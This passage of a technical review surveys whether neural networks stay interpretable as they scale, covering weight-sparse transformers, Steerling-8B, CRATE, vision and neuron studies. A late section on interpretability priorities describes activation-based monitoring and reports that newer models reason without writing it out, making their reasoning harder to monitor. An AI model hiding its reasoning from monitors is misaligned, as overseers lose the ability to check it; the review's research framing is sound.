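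The theorem is close to Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanations, and it applies to explanations meant to reproduce every output, which a coarse-graining is not. The black blocks of Rule 146 leave out most of what the automaton does but always describe the rest correctly. The comparison with expert systems is also weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. XCON and Cyc show how hard it is for people to write enough rules in advance, whereas a researcher examining a trained network is looking for structure that already exists. The paper still describes interpretability research as valuable for explaining local causes and narrowing the most dangerous blind spots.

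A pair of equally capable systems, one clearly easier to understand than the other, would settle the question, but neither side has yet shown one. Networks trained with most of their connections removed are one attempt to build such a pair.

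## Measuring networks built to be interpretable as they are scaled up

To show that one of two equally capable networks is easier to understand, researchers need a measure of how readable each one is. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI counted the connections that a network needs for a simple task. They trained small language models on Python code. Some were ordinary "dense" transformers, and the others had weights that were nearly all zero.

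### Setting most of the weights to zero

In a dense transformer, every neuron can read every entry in a token's list of numbers. Gao and colleagues removed most of these connections during training by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every step and setting the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually lowered the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily combine many unrelated concepts, and a model that spreads one concept over many neurons has fewer connections left for other computations.

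To measure the effect, they wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, single or double. Another is to choose between ".add" and "+=" after a variable's name, which depends on whether the variable holds a set or a string. For each task, a program looks for the smallest circuit that still reaches a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer, when every other part of the network is held at its average value. A model counts as more interpretable if these circuits have fewer connections on average.

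The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Gao and colleagues also ablated only the circuit, and the rest of the network then did badly on the task.

### Closing a string and closing a list

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one entry in a token's list of numbers. In code such as print("hello"), the model treats the opening parenthesis and the quotation mark as a single token. In the first layer, one neuron is positive for this token whether the mark is single or double. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the token and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, which makes the matching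 closing mark more likely.

A person can follow the circuit and say what each step is for, so it is a white box for this task. But its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in the training data.

The circuit for closing lists is a more convincing example, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict mistakes by the full model, with no part of the network removed. The model must output either one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head makes the model output two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the signal is 1 at every opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. One open bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, while two in 50 tokens give only 0.04. The model should therefore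 close a long nested list as if it were flat, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Gao and colleagues also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it.

Gao and colleagues examined only three tasks this closely. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. In the list circuit, six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. They think this circuit would be hard to trace for someone who didn't know the task in advance.

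### What growth did to the circuits

Scaling up a sparse model can make its circuits smaller or larger, depending on what is increased. When Gao and colleagues made the models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the models predicted code better and their circuits became smaller. A wider model has more possible positions for the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed width made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

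Gao and colleagues found that wider models offer a better trade-off between ability and interpretability, at least in the range they tested. But they write that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge.

The other obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, partly because today's hardware and software handle scattered zeros poorly. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore get a much better model by training a dense one. Gao and colleagues don't expect to train frontier models this way. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to look in dense models for the patterns they find. In a later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to train a special model as a downside that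 the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

### Whether the small circuits are real

A search for the smallest circuit that gives the right answers may find one the network doesn't use. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on children's stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits than a dense model. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes.

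Another experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In all the sentences available to the search, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could use the gender of the first name or take the opposite of the second. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs met the target. Many of these found only the second method, which always fails if both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it can't have been relying on that method.

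Drori set the removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which Drori suspects gives more faithful circuits. The fault also lies with the search for circuits, so it doesn't show that sparse training fails. But it weakens the 16-fold figure, which compares the smallest circuits that can do a task, and these may not be the circuits the models use. The prediction about long lists is better evidence because Gao and colleagues tested it on the full model.

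### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from single weights, whereas the search for circuits starts from a chosen task. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on ordinary text from the model's subject area, and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short Python function. One successful rule was that the weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

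To check a rule, they switched the weight back on only where the rule applied. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and switching the weight on everywhere else could undo at most 25%. A rule that covered more than half of the text didn't count. They then repeated the check on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on one new sample | Nonzero weights that passed reliably on ten |
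|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models is large, and the order stayed the same whichever of four language models wrote the rules. The percentages varied by up to 30 points on the less strict test, so they shouldn't be read as fixed properties of the networks.

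Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation if the zeros count, which is true, but zeros don't need explaining. About ten of every 1,000 weights in the Python model are not zero, and one or two of those have a reliable rule. An assessor would worry about the other eight or nine, though some of them may have a clear role that a rule about neighbouring words can't express. Even a successful rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes.

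The test does not yet show how size affects interpretability. The two sparse models differ in training data and design as well as size, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave larger sparse models to future work.

### Switching off most of the neurons

Keeping all the weights but letting only a few neurons be active at a time takes less compute. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained small models on simple stories in this way. The main model has 8,192 neurons in the feed-forward part of each of its five layers, and only the eight most active keep their values for each token.

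The readability test had a language model describe a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then use the description to guess which of 20 other passages would activate it. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, where chance is 50%. A dense model as wide as the sparse one reached only 66.7%, so the extra neurons explain little of the gain. For 14 of 15 further sentences, a circuit of at most 50 neurons was enough to reproduce the model's prediction, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

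To see how this sparsity affects predictions, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and numbers of active neurons. Reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight made predictions slightly worse, and making the model about 2.3 times as wide compensated for this. At the greatest width, with eight active neurons, almost 23% of neurons were practically never active. They tested readability on only one of the sparse models, so the results don't show whether neurons stay readable as such a model grows.

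### Steerling-8B and its sum of concepts

Sparse training is meant to make a network's internals readable. Guide Labs, which sells interpretable language models, leaves the internals mostly unchanged and adds a readable step near the end. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, and concludes that interpretability improves with scale. Scale here mainly means the computation used in training.

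Before the output layer scores the possible tokens, Steerling-8B's concept module splits the last layer's list of numbers into a part for named concepts, a part for unnamed concepts, and a remainder:

score of a token = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model has 33,732 named concepts, ranging from broad themes such as politics to narrow ones such as a particular programming technique. Language models produced the names by tagging millions of documents and grouping the tags. The model also learns roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, each concept's contribution to the score can be calculated exactly.

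Suppose the word "goal" has a score of 10. A concept for football might contribute 4, one for sports journalism 1, the unnamed concepts 4.5 and the remainder 0.5. The exact sum alone means little, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the numbers would add up even if the concepts were random. Madsen and colleagues recognise this problem and try to keep the remainder small by randomly dropping it during training and penalising the model if the unnamed concepts fail to capture what the named ones miss.

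### A definition with five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if it meets five conditions for a given kind of explanation and set of interventions. For concepts, the conditions and the evidence are roughly as follows.

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence for Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts take part in computing the output | True by design |
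| Agreement | The explanation predicts what happens if someone changes a concept | Exact for changes inside the concept module |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for such changes | Training included added concepts only in a later stage |
| Interpretation | Each name describes its concept accurately | A language model rated the match at 3.77 out of 5 |
| Coverage | The concepts account for a chosen share of the prediction | 87.6%, including unnamed concepts |

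The definition is more precise than most and makes clear which claims an assessor can check. Madsen and colleagues deliberately limit it, writing that they do not mean "total mechanistic transparency" and do not claim that people can understand the entire model. An ordinary transformer with billions of weights still detects which concepts are present, so a reader can see that football made "goal" more likely, but not why the network detected football. Steerling-8B is therefore a grey box, like the model in *Greybox XAI*, which has an opaque part that detects pointed arches and a readable part that infers the architectural style.

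Nine annotators looked at lists of words typical of 100 concepts, and in 55% of their responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, annotators rated the automatic names as fitting the words better than names written by people (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5). These ratings are good evidence that the names suit the texts, but they don't show that the model's internal version of a concept matches its name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a direction labelled "sports" that could also carry information about gender.

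### Predicted and measured values at eight billion parameters

Four measures tracked interpretability as the models grew. Concept loss is the error in detecting which named concepts a passage contains. Independence loss measures how much information the named and unnamed parts share. Concept contribution is the share of a score that comes from concepts, named or not, rather than from the remainder. Concept alignment is the language model's rating of whether the words a concept promotes fit its name.

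Madsen and colleagues trained families of small models over a thousandfold range of computation, and all four measures improved on average. They fitted two sets of curves to the small models' results and extended them to Steerling-8B. One set used only the total computation, and the other used the number of parameters and the amount of training text separately.

| Measure | Better if | Predicted from computation | Predicted from parameters and text | Measured |
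|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Three of the four predictions are less informative than their apparent closeness suggests. The concept loss is an average over more than 33,000 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any one passage. In one test of the labelling program, a passage had about eight concepts. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability for every passage would have a loss of about 0.0023, so a loss of 0.002 is weak evidence of how well the model detects concepts.

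Concept contribution has a different weakness, which is that it counts named and unnamed concepts together. In the "goal" example, it is 95% because the concepts contribute 9.5 of the 10 points. It would still be 95% if the named concepts contributed 0.5 points and the unnamed ones 9, although a reader would then understand almost none of the score. An assessor would want the share contributed by named concepts alone.

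The independence loss was better than the first prediction but about two and a half times as high as the second. The curves based on computation alone explain only about half to three quarters of the variation between the small models. The other curves fit more closely, but the two sets give different long-run predictions. For concept alignment in this family of models, one curve levels off at 3.92 and the other keeps rising towards the maximum of 5. Choosing between them would require testing larger models.

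The measured values also come from a version of Steerling-8B that had an extra stage of training with different settings. In that stage, Madsen and colleagues dropped the remainder more often and changed the penalty for overlap, and both changes directly affect the measures. Before that stage, the independence loss was 1.907, the concept contribution 0.851 and the alignment 3.730. It would have been fairer to compare these values with the curves from models trained the original way.

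The smallest models may also make the trend look stronger than it is. The concept module makes up about 89% of a model with ten million parameters but only about 4% of Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues say that having such a large library made the smallest models worse at predicting text. It could plausibly have made them worse at handling concepts too. If so, some of the improvement with scale would come from the module taking up a smaller share of the model, and that part of the improvement would fade once the share is small.

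Steerling-8B's interpretable design seems to reduce its ability moderately. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with two to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. This loss is much smaller than for weight-sparse models, but the concept module also makes much less of the network readable.

### Problems that appeared only in the large model

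In the final third of the full training run, the independence loss rose sharply and peaked at about 2.7, as the named and unnamed concepts became entangled. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to two schedules that reached their hardest settings together. Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden words, and by then most of the words were hidden. The model also had to rely more on its own guesses about which concepts were present and less on the correct labels. The extra stage reduced the entanglement, so better settings may prevent it. The problem had not appeared in small trials, so trends from small models can miss problems that arise at full scale.

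Steering is a more direct test of the concepts. If a direction in the model represents football, adding it to the model's activations should produce text about football. Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 random concepts before the extra stage. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept came through and for the quality of the writing. Steering scored 1.072 for the concept and 0.972 for quality, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.908 and 1.588. Prompting also had the higher combined score, 1.156 to 1.020. About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept module, however strongly the researchers added them.

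They then trained the model to respond to added concepts, and steering's combined score rose to 1.148, still slightly below prompting's score on the earlier version. The design alone therefore did not guarantee the link between a concept's direction and the resulting text, even though the sum of contributions had been exact from the start.

### CRATE and layers derived from an objective

An earlier attempt used the words "white-box" for the way its layers were derived. In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), Yu, Buchanan and colleagues began with a mathematical goal for the lists of numbers inside a network and worked out what each layer should do to approach it. They called the resulting design CRATE. Its goal is to make

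R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

as large as possible, where Z holds the lists for all the tokens. R is large if the lists are varied overall. Rᶜ is small if they are compact within each of several learned groups of directions. The last term counts the entries that are not zero, and λ sets its weight. Each layer has an attention step, which is supposed to reduce Rᶜ, and a second step that pushes more entries to zero.

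This use of the colours is closer to Karplus's, in which a model's colour depends on how it was built. In CRATE, a reader knows what each layer is for but not what its learned parameters mean, so the model doesn't meet Lipton's condition of decomposability.

Enlarging the first version from about 23 million parameters to 78 million raised its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, only from 70.8% to 71.3%. Yang and colleagues changed the second step and the training method in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (2024), and their two main models reached 83.2% and 85.1%. As evidence of interpretability, they showed that larger models were better at separating objects from the background without being trained to do so. This suggests the models represent objects more cleanly, but it doesn't test whether a person can follow the computation.

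*An In-Depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (Hu, Zou and Xu, 2024) examines whether CRATE's layers actually optimize the objective they were designed for. It identifies a problem in the attention step, where the working version of CRATE keeps only part of the derived formula. To illustrate with a single number z, suppose the layer should reduce ½ ln(1 + z²), which means moving z towards zero. For small z, the slope is roughly z − z³, so a step of size 0.5 from z = 0.5 gives 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.125) = 0.3125. If the layer keeps only the cubic term, the same step gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.5625, which moves z away from zero and increases the quantity the step was supposed to reduce.

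The goal itself still seems useful. Hu and colleagues found that it predicted performance on new images better than several standard measures across many variants of the design, and that adding it to the training objective improved accuracy. But someone who calls CRATE white-box because of its derivation should check that the layers in the finished program still do what the derivation says.

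## Measuring ordinary neural networks explained after training, as they are scaled up

Developers train most large language models for ability alone, without sparse weights or concept modules. Researchers can still look for structure in the finished network, and if they find enough, the model becomes closer to grey-box than it was. A larger version might be harder to explain.

### Olah's curve

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a fairly hopeful view of interpreting neural networks as they are scaled up. He attributed the view to Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, but warned that the post was an interpretation and might not match what Olah believed.

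The post describes a curve of interpretability against capability. Interpretability starts high, with models such as linear regression, then falls because somewhat stronger models can't represent the concepts they need and rely on confused ones. It rises again as models improve and their concepts become crisper, until they reach about human level. After that it falls, because the concepts are still crisp but increasingly alien to people. Hubinger suspected that this last fall might not happen if people had help from AI in interpreting the models.

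The post's evidence for the rise was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is more interpretable than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. This compares only two models, and the curve has no units. To test the curve, researchers would have to apply one measure of readability, using the same tools, to models that differ in ability but in little else. A fall followed by a rise would support the middle of the curve, while a flat line would be evidence against it.

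The final fall is harder to test, because a concept that people can't name may be either alien or just confused. One way to tell would be to check whether a computer-generated description can predict when the concept is active. If it can, but people still can't understand the description, the concept is crisp but alien.

### Units in larger vision models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a test of this kind on nine image classifiers with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. The smallest was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, so their comparison starts roughly where Olah's ended.

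Participants looked at nine images that strongly activated one unit of a network and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new images activated the unit more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. They did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million didn't make models easier to interpret overall either.

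The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the ones that activated each unit most and least in the whole dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme images, taken from the 99th percentile of activations, accuracy dropped sharply. People could recognise the images that activated a unit most without knowing much about how it responded to others.

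This counts against a rise in readability over that range of models. But the range is only about 13-fold, and the test would miss any concept that a network spreads over several units. Cost is also a problem. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At that rate, testing a language model with a million neurons would cost about $3.6 million, which helps explain why later studies used language models as judges.

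### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

Testing neurons one at a time doesn't show how the parts of a network work together on a task. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, looked for a circuit in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. A well-known earlier circuit study used a version of GPT-2 about 600 times smaller than Chinchilla.

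To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which answer is right and then output its letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied only the second step. Chinchilla picked the right letter 68% of the time on a standard exam benchmark, while a version with seven billion parameters did so 26% of the time, about the same as guessing.

They measured how much each attention head and each feed-forward layer adds directly to the score of the correct letter. Of the 5,200 components, 45 supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. As a check, they ran the model on one question and replaced the outputs of these 45 components with their outputs from another question that had a different answer. The model then mostly gave the other question's letter.

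The most interesting of the 45 are attention heads that find the letter next to the correct answer and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these heads look for something like "the Nth item in a list". They reduced the numbers that the heads use for this search to three dimensions, with no loss of performance on ordinary questions, and then tested the guess by changing the questions. Changing the punctuation had no real effect, but when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the simplified heads recovered only a third to half of the performance, as measured by loss. The heads must therefore also respond to something specific to A, B, C and D.

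So the researchers could locate where Chinchilla chooses the letter, but could explain only part of what the heads respond to. The study shows that the methods for finding a circuit work on a 70-billion-parameter model. It can't show whether circuits become harder to explain as models grow, because the smaller versions of Chinchilla couldn't do the task.

### Superposition and attribution graphs

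Many researchers thought they were struggling because they were studying the wrong units. The AI company Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand, because many respond to seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation was superposition. A network with more concepts than neurons can represent each concept as a pattern over several neurons. For example, two numbers can encode three concepts as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The patterns overlap, but the network can distinguish the concepts as long as two rarely occur together.

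A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo this. It learns a long list of patterns, called features, and rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few of them. People then interpret the features instead of the neurons. This post-hoc explanation has imperfect fidelity because the rewritten activations don't exactly match the originals.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers used a related method to draw attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. They replaced the feed-forward layers with an approximation made of readable features and traced which features increased which others, one prompt at a time. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas through features for Texas to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

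This gives an assessor the causal trace they want, with a stated meaning at each main step. But *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also leave out what determined which words the attention heads read from.

### The return to neurons

More recent work suggests that researchers gave up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse and faithful as those made of sparse autoencoder features.

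In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audit counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata and Olah found the circuit that first introduced superposition to the field, and Cammarata now thinks they misread it.

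The figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as a single job that branched out, but someone else might count two. The figure also changes with how many weak activations the judge includes, and Cammarata describes it as a rough indication.

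In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. By 2026, the models, the tools and the definition of an interpretable neuron had all changed, so comparing the 2023 and 2026 figures can't show how interpretability changes with model size.

In Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1, newer design features raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular cars. If this is right, small networks have coarse concepts rather than the confused ones Olah's curve predicts, and the dip in the curve was largely due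 to poor design.

### Predicting neurons from their descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion study, reports more precise measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If the model had typically given the right token a probability of 13.5%, that would fall to about 12.8%.

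They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and used the description to fill in its strong activations token by token, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage.

Telling a neuron's passages from random text is fairly easy, much like the easy version of the photograph test. The descriptions work best for strong activations. This was a serious weakness in the vision study but matters less here, because the ablation shows that the model can mostly work without weak activations.

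A commenter, testingthewaters (2026), raised a better objection in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. People want interpretability partly to anticipate what a model will do in new situations, so a description that works only on familiar text would be of little use for safety assurance. Researchers should therefore also test the descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

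*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output, as well as what activates them. One neuron in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model activates for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes "John" more likely, which connects these seemingly unrelated questions, since the tool is called John the Ripper. An automatic description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John.

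In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time. Rarely adding two at once is a weaker condition than having only one job, because a neuron could add different concepts in different texts. They read the outputs with the Jacobian lens, which can be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the lens averages over many positions in texts, some of which corrupt the average, and they offer an improved version.

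### More neurons per token in larger models

Even if each neuron stays readable, a larger model might use more of them. The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai tested this in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they measured how many of the most active neurons they had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%, the same rise as in the Goodfire study.

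The table shows the results for four families of dense models.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

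In all four families, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the total number of neurons rose much faster than the share fell, so the number needed rose too. At ten seconds per description, reading the descriptions of all the neurons needed for one token would take 39 hours for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 33 days for the largest.

These counts probably overstate the work needed to explain a single answer. The most active neurons are not always the most important, so a better selection method might keep fewer. A person may also want to know only why the model preferred one word to another, and a much smaller circuit can explain that. Still, this is the most direct evidence here on the effect of model size, because inneratom-ai applied one test to many models. inneratom-ai also points out that the Goodfire study left one always-on expert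 untouched. Counting that expert raises the share of active neurons the Goodfire method keeps from about 8% to 18%.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. This could happen even if no neuron became harder to read, because larger models have more neurons to explain.

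### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. For example, Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own activations into text. The company is starting to base its production monitors on such tools, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

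Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly.

One reason for Anthropic's shift is that people may learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So the need to examine models' internals seems to grow with capability, whether or not doing so gets harder.

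Lindsey calls methods that inspect activations "white-box monitoring", where "white-box" refers only to access to the activations. Translating an activation into text produces a post-hoc explanation, which can be fluent but wrong. An assessor would want to know whether changing the activation has the effect that the text implies.

Partial understanding can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further.

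### Which label fits a current large model

The table applies the earlier criteria to a dense or mixture-of-experts language model with tens of billions of parameters or more. It assumes the assessor has the weights and the best tools described above.

| Criterion | Does the model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Lipton: simulatability | No, one token takes billions of multiplications |
| Lipton: decomposability | Partly, since most neurons seem to have a short description but most weights do not |
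| Lipton: algorithmic transparency | No, training has no guarantee of a unique solution |
| Creel: functional | No for the whole model, partly for a few tasks such as choosing a letter |
| Creel: structural | Only for the few circuits that researchers have worked out |
| Creel: run | If the developer logs the inputs, weights and settings |
| Humphreys: transparent to a person in time to act | No |
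| Kalmykovs: operational | Yes, a person can read or change any value |
| Kalmykovs: semantic | No, the meanings don't come from a theory of the domain |
| Causal trace of one output | Sometimes, and usually with gaps |

"Black-box" is still the right label for an ordinary neural network's computation as a whole. "Grey-box" is fair for a particular kind of output if someone has traced how the model produces it and checked the trace by intervention, as with the Dallas prompt. The label should name that kind of output, because a good explanation of how a model finds state capitals is not evidence about how it writes code.

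The partial pass on decomposability is the easiest entry to overrate, because describing each neuron doesn't determine what the network outputs. In the small loan network, the first neuron counts the conditions an applicant meets, the second is active only if the applicant meets both, and the network subtracts the second from the first. If a different network subtracted twice the second neuron, both neurons would have the same descriptions, but the output for an applicant who meets both conditions would be 2 − 2 = 0, and the bank would refuse its best applicants.

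Only the weight between the second neuron and the output shows the difference. A large language model has billions of weights, and its attention heads also determine, separately for each text, which tokens affect which others. A list of neuron descriptions includes neither the weights nor these attention patterns, so even a complete and accurate list would not solve the composition problem.
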